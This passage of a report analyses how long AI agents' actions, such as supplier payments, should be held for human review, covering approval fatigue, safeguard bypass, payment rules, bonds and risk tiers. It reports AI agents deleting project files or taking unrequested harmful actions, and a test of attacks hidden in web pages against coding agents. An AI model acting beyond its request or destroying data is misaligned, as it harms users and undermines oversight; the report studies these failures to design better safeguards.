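Short waits seem to irritate people less than designers often assume. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 crowdworkers to do tasks such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend, with help from a language model set to begin each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the delay barely changed how people used the assistant. Those who waited only two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, although the same model wrote them all. Many participants took a longer delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, but some long waits frustrated people or made them doubt its reliability.

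The participants couldn't switch the delay off, and they were waiting for text rather than for a payment that a haulier needed. The higher ratings are also a warning, because if people think a slower answer is more careful, they may trust a payment more after a day's hold, even if nobody checked it.

A pause is more likely to improve a decision if people have something to examine during it. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who reported high trust in an AI had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before making their final decision. They relied on the AI less when it was wrong, and their decisions became more accurate. When trust was low, participants instead saw an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation appeared, and this didn't make them more willing to accept good advice. The first pause was meant to reduce overreliance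 and the second to reduce underreliance, so the results aren't directly comparable, but only the first gave people time to examine the recommendation. A clerk reviewing a payment would similarly gain more from seeing it next to the invoice during a pause than from seeing a progress bar.

Forcing people to stop and think doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance on AI were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether a hold works, and matter mainly as a warning that people may stop checking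 the actions or find a way around the hold.

### Inattentive approval

The largest body of data on inattentive approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful user would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do read some requests. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, whereas answering a permission prompt mostly involves judging whether a single command is acceptable.

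An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

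Anthropic published this result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a dangerous command, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may make up more of the later group. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. The low overall rate is therefore better evidence than the decline, though fatigue is a plausible reason for both.

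People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

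The group that decided on every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the group with standing rules, or roughly 60% against 40% by Yan's counts. Both rates are far above 13.6%, for several possible reasons. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, had nothing to do but supervise, and had just practised judging similar actions. A person may be a fairly good check on a few readable requests but a poor one after fifty shell commands in the middle of other work.

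However, reducing the number of prompts wasn't enough to make people more careful. The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved many of the actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The rules also didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

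Software practitioners describe a similar mixture of care and habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Answer (respondents could choose several) | Share |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
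| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the last one is probably too low. One interviewee recalled that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing and only test the result.

Most respondents said they pay more attention when more is at stake. For example, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through most of the clearly dangerous commands, so a company shouldn't count on tired staff to become alert when a dangerous request appears.

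Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest two early signs that reviewers have probably stopped reading. Either reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated actions take no longer to review than simple ones. The paper acknowledges that measuring this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff.

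### Bypass

Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, and the setting's name begins with "dangerously". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this unsafe in most situations. Even so, 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off, according to the company's August 2026 figures. 62% of users have either used this setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

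The second figure overstates how many people have given up control, since it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once. Letting the agent list the files in a folder without asking, for example, gives up very little. But permissions are often broader than they look. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly everything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

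In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In one example, a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex shows a long command and offers to stop asking for approval to use the editing tool it relies on. A user who accepts this offer also approves future edits with that tool.

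Zhong and colleagues found that the way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action, and some reports involved both. The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely, because measuring risk also requires a count of uses. They are 28% of the total, and if a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, one would expect about that share even if prompts had no effect. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products and periods.

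A user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The user had a good reason to do this for one task, but the protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A bypass that covered only the duplicates, or that expired after an hour, might have prevented the loss.

When people bypass a safeguard, they often can't repair the damage afterwards. In 40% of the reports that make the outcome clear, some or all of the data was permanently lost. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known, later in 10% and never in 8%. These figures come from public reports, so they probably leave out harm that nobody noticed.

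Users can get around a hold that they can't turn off by doing the action by hand or with another product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found no way to stop ChatGPT's chat mode from asking for approval of actions that its permissions covered, but its users still have these alternatives. Even careful people sometimes act by hand. Two of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed would rather make risky changes themselves than let an agent make them. In a company, doing so could avoid the agent's mistakes but also bypass a second person's check.

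### How bypass changes the best length

The calculation of the best hold assumed that every action waits the full time the designer sets. If users are more likely to bypass longer holds, adding an hour catches more errors among the actions that still wait, but fewer actions wait.

Suppose the share of payments that still go through a hold of h hours is e^(−h/20). About 5% of payments then bypass a one-hour hold and 70% bypass a one-day hold. As before, errors take four hours to surface on average, so the share of all errors that the hold catches is

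e^(−h/20) × (1 − e^(−h/4)).

(The numbers are illustrative. They don't come from a study, and the prompt data can't supply them, because they don't measure how bypass changes with the length of a wait.)

| Hold | Payments still held | Errors caught among those | Errors caught among all payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% | 39% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 82% | 63% | 52% |
| 7.2 hours | 70% | 83% | 58% |
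| 10.1 hours | 60% | 92% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 30% | over 99% | 30% |
| 48 hours | 9% | over 99% | 9% |

Protection peaks at about 58% with a hold of about 7.2 hours and declines with longer holds. A one-day hold catches almost every error in the payments that wait, but it protects the company less than a two-hour hold because most payments then bypass the queue. The bookkeeper might not notice, since the payments still in the queue would look safer than before. To see the decline, the company would have to count the payments on its bank statement that never went through the queue.

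If m is the average time to detection and b is the time scale of bypass (here 20 hours), the hold with the greatest protection is

m × ln(1 + b/m).

For very impatient users (b = 5 hours), the best hold is 3.2 hours, which catches 29% of errors. For patient users (b = 100 hours), the best hold is 13 hours, which catches 84%.

Faster checks catch more errors per hour and allow a shorter, less irritating hold. If the average time to detect an error falls from four hours to one, the best hold shrinks from 7.2 hours to three, and the share of errors caught rises from 58% to 82%. No hold length could achieve that with the slower check.

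In the payment example, waiting costs $2 an hour and the expected loss without a hold is $100 per payment. If a payment that bypasses the hold has no delay cost but carries the full risk, the cheapest hold is about 6.2 hours, with an average cost of $51 per payment. If the company ignored bypass and kept the 10.1-hour hold, the average cost would be $57, compared with $28 if everyone complied. Shortening the hold therefore saves about $5 per payment, while persuading people not to bypass it could save more than $20.

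The formula assumes that users decide whether to bypass the hold separately for each payment. But the user who turned off Cursor's protection didn't turn it back on. If people behave like that, a company that starts with a two-day hold and later cuts it to four hours won't bring back the users who already bypass it. It would be safer to start with a short hold and lengthen it if errors get through.

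The formula also assumes that payments that bypass the hold are as likely to be wrong as the others. The risk would be lower if the clerk bypassed the hold only for payments she had already checked against the invoice, and higher if she bypassed it mainly when she was in a hurry.

### Pauses that save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that people can prefer more interruptions if they come at useful moments. A hold therefore won't necessarily lead users to bypass it, and designers don't always need to interrupt people as little as possible.

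In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip. Most of the agents' work contained errors. Participants usually checked whether the result was right, then went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid everything from the wrong step onwards. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work.

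Zhou and colleagues built a model that places pauses to minimise the expected total time. It uses the probability that the agent gets each step right and how long confirming, diagnosing and redoing take. They assume that one wrong step spoils all the later ones, and that confirming a step also confirms everything before it. The model calculates the best next pause from every point in the task, working backwards from the last step.

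Suppose an agent takes ten steps of ten seconds each and gets the second one wrong. If the user finds the mistake at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 90 seconds. If the agent pauses after the fourth step and the user finds the mistake then, it has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake is in the ninth step instead, the user finds nothing at the pause but can later start diagnosing from the fifth step.

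The researchers tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task both with the model's pauses and with a single check at the end. The pauses reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Only the position of the error changed the picture much:

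| Position of the error | Effect of the pauses on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% shorter |
| Middle | about 2% shorter |
| Late | 4.5% longer |

Most participants (77%) disagreed that the pauses had disrupted their work, which contradicts the claim that people resent every interruption. They could see the benefit immediately, because a pause often revealed a mistake that would have taken longer to fix later. A clerk who waits a day for a payment that was already correct doesn't get this benefit.

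The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether users will bypass the pauses. It lasted about 15 minutes, whereas people may need weeks of similar requests before they stop reading them or turn them off. The comparison also included only runs that contained an error, and pauses only add time to a run without one. If they add 12 seconds to such a run, roughly what they added when the error came late, they would save time overall only if at least a quarter of runs contained an error. The model would place fewer pauses for a more accurate agent, which could reduce this loss.

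Participants in the study considered shopping trivial and expected few pauses, but the agent often made mistakes when shopping. A pause can therefore seem pointless to users even when the error rate fully justifies it. Showing them how often the agent has recently made mistakes might help, though the study didn't test this.

Zhong and colleagues instead hold the effects of an agent's work without stopping the agent. Like the monitoring software in *Kairos*, their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files. It applies them only after the user reviews and accepts them. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because a read can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and needed fewer responses from users. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects,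 the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. The changes in the other three stayed pending, so the user could still reject them.

This replaces many small prompts with one larger review at the end, which a tired user could approve just as carelessly. It also brings back the late check that participants in Zhou and colleagues' study disliked because they found it hard to trace a mistake through a whole run. A company could combine the two methods. Its payment agent could pause once after matching the day's invoices to suppliers, so that the clerk can correct a wrong match before the agent prepares the payments. The agent could then hold the finished batch until the bookkeeper has compared the amounts with the invoices.

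## Competition and rules on minimum delay

A company that dislikes a hold can also switch to a vendor whose agent works without one. This could push vendors to drop holds that benefit their customers. Buyers notice speed on the first day but may not discover errors for months, and some of the losses fall on other people, such as a supplier or the buyer's own customers. A vendor that drops its hold therefore looks better than it is and gains customers, and other vendors have to drop their holds to compete.

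In the payment example, the best hold costs about $20 in waiting and leaves $8 in losses from errors, compared with $100 without a hold. A buyer who counts all the losses will want the hold, but one who notices or bears less than about 22% of them will find the agent without a hold cheaper.

### When dropping a hold pays

Suppose two vendors have 50 customers each, and each customer brings in $1,000 of profit a year. If only one vendor drops its hold, it takes 30 customers from the other. Without a hold, a fifth of customers suffer a serious error and leave before bringing in any profit. With a hold, none do. (All these numbers are invented.)

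| | B keeps its hold | B drops its hold |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its hold** | A $50,000, B $50,000 | A $20,000, B $64,000 |
| **A drops its hold** | A $64,000, B $20,000 | A $40,000, B $40,000 |

A and B each earn more by dropping their hold, whatever the other does. So both drop it, and each earns $40,000 instead of the $50,000 they would earn if both kept it. Twenty customers suffer a serious error, and the table doesn't include harm to anyone else.

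Now suppose buyers can compare error rates before they choose, and 20 customers move to whichever vendor is the only one with a hold:

| | B keeps its hold | B drops its hold |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its hold** | A $50,000, B $50,000 | A $70,000, B $24,000 |
| **A drops its hold** | A $24,000, B $70,000 | A $40,000, B $40,000 |

Both vendors now do better with a hold, whatever the other does.

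Liability can have the same effect even if buyers can't see error rates. Suppose customers still prefer the faster agent, as in the first table, but the vendor must pay for each serious error. If A alone drops its hold, 16 of its customers suffer an error, so dropping it stops being worthwhile once an error costs A more than $875. If B has already dropped its hold, A should keep its own only if an error would cost it more than $2,000. Between these two amounts, each vendor does best by matching the other, so the market could stay with both holds in place or with neither, depending on where it started.

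### What agent vendors advertise

Vendors advertise uninterrupted work. Anthropic promotes automatic approval in Claude Code as a way to leave the agent running for hours on large tasks. One customer, Nuro, has agents do research overnight and have finished code changes ready for review by morning. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who use automatic approval produce about 25% more pull requests.

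This doesn't show that automatic approval caused the increase. Users chose to adopt it, and people who already produced a lot of code had the most to gain from fewer interruptions. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value. The change of default on 14 August 2026 would allow a better test, because automatic approval became the default for new sessions on Team plans but stayed optional on Enterprise plans for the time being. Anthropic could compare how output changed on the two plans around that date, counting everyone on each plan, not only those who kept the new setting.

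Automatic approval replaces the prompts with an automatic check, so it isn't a clear case of a vendor sacrificing safety for speed. In Anthropic's own tests, described earlier, the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. The sessions weren't a random sample, and a model graded them. But if the prompts protected people as little as these results suggest, users lost little by giving them up, and the last step of the argument fails.

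Vendors also compete on safety. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against 72 attacks hidden in material such as web pages, with ten attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic approval, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. The comparison warrants caution because one competitor paid for it and because OpenAI had released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test covered deliberate attacks, not honest mistakes such as a wrong amount. Still, a vendor would be unlikely to publish these figures if it thought buyers cared only about speed. Another customer, Gusto, adopted automatic approval because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

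The premise about losses to others is easier to support. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, also hurt car rental firms and their customers. Railway's response shows that a vendor can add a delay after an incident, but that delay was a soft delete, which barely inconveniences the vendor's customers. It is therefore weak evidence about whether they would accept a hold that made them wait.

None of these cases shows a customer leaving a vendor because its agent waited, or a vendor dropping a timed hold to keep up with a rival. The competition argument is plausible, but for agents it rests almost entirely on reasoning.

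### Speed and delay in payment rules

Payment regulators have had to choose between speed and delay for years, and different regulators have made different choices. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), an instant payment in euros must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this since October 2025, and they can't charge more for it than for an ordinary transfer.

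The main safeguard comes before the payment. When the payer enters the payee's details, the bank checks whether the name matches the account. If it doesn't, the bank warns the payer, and if it almost matches, the bank shows the real name. The payer can still go ahead. If the money goes to the wrong account because the bank didn't do the check properly, the bank must refund it.

This check wouldn't have stopped the €7,400 payment, because the name and account were right and only the amount was wrong. Companies that submit payments in batches can also opt out of the check. But the regulation doesn't prevent a company from holding its own payments. The ten seconds begin when the bank receives the order, or at a later time the payer and bank have agreed on, so the bookkeeper could schedule each payment for the next day.

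The regulation also moves one slow check out of the payment process. Many banks used to check both parties to every transfer against sanctions lists. Most of the matches were false alarms, but banks couldn't investigate them within seconds, so they rejected the payments. Banks that offer instant payments must now check their own customers against the asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and may not repeat this check during an instant payment. An agent's operator could similarly verify suppliers' bank details in advance, so that payments don't have to wait for that check.

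In the UK, a bank must normally credit a payment by the end of the next business day, according to the official summary of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Since October 2024, it has been allowed until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after receiving the order.

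In *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, explains how banks should use this power. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide, and must release the payment as soon as it has established that it should, even if the four days aren't over. The UK delay is therefore a hold until checked, with a maximum length, that applies only to suspicious payments.

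The power covers only fraud, so a bank couldn't use it for an agent's own mistake. It might apply if a fraudster had manipulated the agent. Some firms also warned the FCA that a payer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank, so the FCA made clear that banks may use the delay to talk the payer out of paying.

The FCA planned to collect data on these delays but doesn't seem to have published an evaluation. It therefore isn't clear how many legitimate payments banks delay for each fraud they stop.

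### A common minimum or default

In April 2026 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed a much broader delay. It would have held most transfers above ₹10,000 for an hour, during which the payer could cancel. The threshold would have spared smaller payments. According to The Indian Express' *Why RBI proposes 1-hour delay for digital payments above Rs 10,000*, transfers above it made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost.

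The RBI hoped that an hour's delay would weaken the fraudster's influence over the victim and give the victim time to reconsider. The delay might therefore help even if nobody else checked the payment. An agent that has misread an invoice won't correct itself just because an hour has passed, so the proposal offers little support for delaying an agent's actions when nobody reviews them.

Kawale's *RBI proposes 1-hour delay for digital payments above ₹10,000 to curb fraud* notes that the delay could conflict with the principle that digital payments are immediate, and that banks would have to spend money and effort to build it. The proposal exempted payments to merchants and recurring payments, and let payers skip the delay for payees they had approved.

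By November, the RBI had reportedly dropped the mandatory hour. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), its new draft would let customers name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person didn't approve within an hour, the bank would cancel the transfer. The hour would thus be optional for customers, and its purpose would be to allow time for consent rather than objection. Payments through UPI, India's instant payment system, would be exempt.

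For agents, a common minimum would solve the problem in the first payoff table, because neither vendor could drop its hold and both would earn $50,000. But the regulator would have to get the length right for everyone, and no competitor could correct a mistake by offering something better. A one-day minimum would waste most of a day if a program found nearly all errors within minutes, and would do harm if the agent were replacing a stolen password.

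A default that users can change, such as GitHub's three-day default for package updates, is less risky. It is most likely to help in the middle case above, where no vendor wants to drop its hold first but each would do so if another did. It does little where a vendor always gains by dropping its hold, because vendors could encourage customers to turn the hold off.

### Making vendors pay for errors

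A regulator can also let vendors decide how long to hold actions and make them pay for the resulting losses. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that giving Indian customers more control shouldn't relieve banks of responsibility for preventing fraud and compensating victims. The draft rules partly reflect this, as they would make banks liable from 2027 for losses caused by their own negligence, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026).

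The UK has gone further by requiring banks and other payment firms, since October 2024, to reimburse eligible victims who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster. The sending and receiving firms share the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The PSR, the UK's payments regulator, reports that firms had reimbursed £243 million by the end of 2025.

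Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) compared the months after the rule took effect with April to December 2023:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam transactions per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |

Comparable scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Firms improved their monitoring and warnings, and several told the evaluators that liability was a main reason. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. This is consistent with liability working, but unusually high rates often fall anyway.

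The benefits may also be smaller than they look. Firms' costs other than reimbursement rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, and losses from scams involving transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If fraudsters had moved that £39 million from domestic payments, the net fall in losses would be £34 million, less than the extra cost. Frontier Economics nevertheless concludes that the measured benefits probably exceeded the costs in the first year. It found more friction in some payments but little evidence of wider harm to customers.

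A vendor that is liable only for errors may hold actions for too long, because customers bear the cost of waiting. If the payment agent's vendor paid for every error but bore only half the cost of delay, it would choose a hold of 12.9 hours instead of the best length, 10.1 hours. If it bore the full cost of delay but only half the cost of errors, it would choose 7.3 hours. The vendor has a reason to choose the best length only if it bears both costs in the same proportion.

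The UK's delay rule partly does this. A bank that delays a suspicious payment must cover any interest and charges the payer incurs as a result, even if it later refuses the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment, so banks still have some reason to wait too long.

Making agent vendors liable would probably be harder. A scam victim usually knows roughly how much money they lost, but a company may be unable to show whether an error came from the agent, the company's own instructions or an outdated catalogue. A small vendor might also be unable to pay.

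### Paying someone else to take the risk

Blockchains have a market in which people pay to avoid a hold. An optimistic rollup processes transactions outside a main blockchain and settles the results on it. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can reverse an error once it is final on the main blockchain. A rollup therefore gives observers typically about a week to challenge a result before anyone can withdraw money based on it.

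A user who doesn't want to wait can use a liquidity provider, a firm or person with money already on the main chain. The provider recomputes the rollup's transactions to check that the withdrawal is valid, then pays the user the amount minus a fee within minutes. After the week, the provider collects the original withdrawal. If the withdrawal turns out to be invalid, the provider bears the loss.

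Fees vary with the amount and with how much money providers have available, but the main costs are easy to estimate. If, for illustration, money costs the provider 8% a year and one withdrawal in 10,000 is invalid despite the check, lending $10,000 for a week costs about $15, plus $1 on average for invalid withdrawals. A fee of 0.16% would cover both. The user pays this small fee instead of waiting, and the challenge period still protects the rollup.

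This works because the provider can verify the withdrawal without waiting for the week to end. To verify the €7,400 payment, a provider would need to see the invoice. A lender with that access could pay the haulier at once and collect the company's payment a day later, after the bookkeeper's check. But if the lender could compare the amounts that quickly, the company could too, and could shorten its own hold. The arrangement is more useful when the company can't speed up its own check but an outsider has better information or can absorb the risk more easily.

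### A bond instead of a wait

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes letting the agent act immediately and setting money aside for victims. Before the action, a contract fixes what the agent may act on, how to repair a mistake, which losses are covered and how to calculate the payout. The agent's operator then locks up a bond.

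Suppose an agent is allowed to delete rows from one part of a recently backed-up database, and it deletes too many. The system first restores the backup. The affected customer then claims compensation for any remaining loss, such as missing rows or downtime, up to a cap. If reliable records establish the loss, the contract's formula determines the payout. Otherwise, the claim goes to arbitration. Anyone can dispute a claim during a challenge period, which delays only the compensation. The agent can keep working as long as the bond covers all open claims plus the largest possible payout for its next action. In one sample contract, the cap is $1,000 and the bond is $10,000, so the agent can continue with up to nine maximum claims open.

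The challenge period protects the operator from inflated claims only if disputing them is worthwhile. The claimant deposits an amount B with the claim, and a challenger deposits γB. A challenger who is right wins B, and one who is wrong loses γB. If inspecting the claim costs k and the claim is false with probability p, the challenger's expected gain is

pB − (1 − p)γB − k.

This is positive when p is above

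p* = (γ + k/B) / (1 + γ).

With invented amounts, the threshold varies widely:

| Claimant's deposit | Challenger's deposit | Cost of inspection | Dispute if the chance of a false claim exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $10 | 55% |
| $100 | $50 | $10 | 40% |
| $20 | $20 | $10 | 75% |
| $20 | $20 | $25 | Never worthwhile |

A smaller deposit for challengers makes disputes more attractive but also encourages frivolous ones. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the challenger disputes the claim whatever the inspection finds. If inspection always reveals the truth, a challenger can dispute only the false claims. Inspecting is then worthwhile once more than k/B of claims are false, which is 10% in the first row. Even then, small claims may attract no challengers. In a simulation where no challenger appeared and claims were inflated, losses rose to about five times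 the normal level.

In simulated database failures, the bond cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout formula did equally well, so the blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust whoever holds the money. Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't tested the system with real customers or real disputes.

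A bond could compensate for errors that take weeks to surface, even though a hold that long wouldn't be worthwhile, because a long claims period costs much less than a long hold. At 8% a year, locking up $10,000 for 30 days costs about $66, whereas holding a single payment that long would cost $1,440 if delay costs $2 an hour. However, a bond doesn't make anyone notice errors sooner, and a customer who never discovers a loss can't claim for it.

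Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers, leaked data and damage to reputation from their design, and recommend strict approval for these instead. Their design would therefore exclude the €7,400 payment, although the loss is easy to measure because the invoice shows that the company overpaid by €5,000. A bond could in principle cover such overpayments, provided that a company couldn't claim for money its supplier had quietly returned. A bond can't cover a leaked password or confidential email in the same way, because nobody can say in advance how much harm the leak will do.

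## Setting holds by class of risk

Some actions by an agent that drafts letters, edits records and pays suppliers need a longer delay than others. A risk-tiered hold sets the delay in advance for each class of action, for example none for drafts and a day for large payments. The company has to decide how to classify actions and how many classification mistakes it can tolerate.

### What puts an action in a tier

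Published schemes mostly sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much harm they can do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use these two criteria to decide which actions a person must approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action in much the same way. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible.

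*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The €7,400 payment meets the first condition, because the company's books show the earlier balance. It fails the other two, because the supplier has the money and only the supplier can return it.

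The third condition concerns an action's effects beyond the company's own systems. A backup can't undo a disclosure, because deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi treat severity as a separate question, since a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. For example, an agent that takes an online shop offline by mistake may cost it a day's sales, even though a single command restores the shop.

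These criteria omit how quickly an error surfaces, which matters just as much. Suppose the company's agent also signs two-year service contracts, and errors in them cost $100 per contract on average, the same as for a payment. Payment errors surface after four hours on average, so a hold of about ten hours works well. A wrong cancellation clause surfaces only when the company tries to cancel, perhaps six months later on average. At $2 an hour, a one-week hold would cost $336 and catch less than 4% of these errors, even if they surfaced at a steady rate.

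Both actions are irreversible, reach outsiders and carry the same expected loss, so a scheme that ignores detection speed would give them the same timer. The contract needs a check before the agent signs it. If a lawyer's check costs $15 and finds 80% of the errors, the total expected cost falls from $100 to $35. If no such check exists and the contract is worth less than $100 to the company, the agent should refuse to sign.

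Slow detection can also make a reversible action harder to reverse, so an edit that is easy to undo within an hour may be hard to undo after a week. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, someone else changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work. Merging the versions preserved both people's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped.

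*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses five criteria, more than most schemes: severity, reversibility, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the action. The independent check criterion is similar to speed of detection, but the company also needs to know when the check will happen, because some checks, such as tax audits, may come years later.

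The company might set its tiers like this (the entries are invented):

| Action | Reversible? | Reaches outsiders? | Possible loss | When errors surface | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes | No | Small | When someone reads it | No hold |
| Edit a customer record | Yes, until others build on it | No | Medium | Within days | No hold, but keep the old version |
| Pay a supplier | Only with the supplier's help | Yes | Large | At the bookkeeper's comparison | Hold until the comparison |
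| Sign a two-year contract | No | Yes | Large | After months | Lawyer's check or refusal |

### When a check is worth its cost

Higher stakes don't always justify more checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves that an imperfect check is worthwhile only when the possible loss falls in a middle range. Outside that range the agent should skip the check, acting if the possible loss is smaller and abstaining if it is larger.

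The paper considers an agent that relies on a stored fact, such as a supplier's bank details, which may be out of date. A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If little is at stake, the agent does best to act even after a bad result. If the stakes are enormous and the check sometimes errs, the risk is too high even after a good result. Checking can therefore pay only if

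p⁺·θ < κ < p⁻·θ,

where θ is the loss from acting on a wrong fact, κ is the cost of abstaining, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the fact is wrong after a good and a bad result. In words, a good result must make acting cheaper than abstaining, and a bad result must make it more expensive. The price of the check narrows the range further.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank details are out of date, abstaining costs $50, and a check costs $5 and is right 95% of the time. A check that finds no problem lowers that chance to 0.6%, and one that finds a problem raises it to 68%. The agent should then pay without checking if the possible loss is below about $126, check first if it is between $126 and $7,600, and abstain if it is higher. With a check that is right 99% of the time, the upper limit for checking rises to $39,600. With a perfect check that costs less than $45, there is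 no upper limit.

A simulated test in the paper varied only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each level. The agent checked in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It took no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss took them in 64.2%. The agent checked more often at each higher level, so the test doesn't show the predicted fall in checks at very high stakes. The simulators also don't score delayed effects, such as those of the bad cancellation clause.

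### Tiers against one fixed hold

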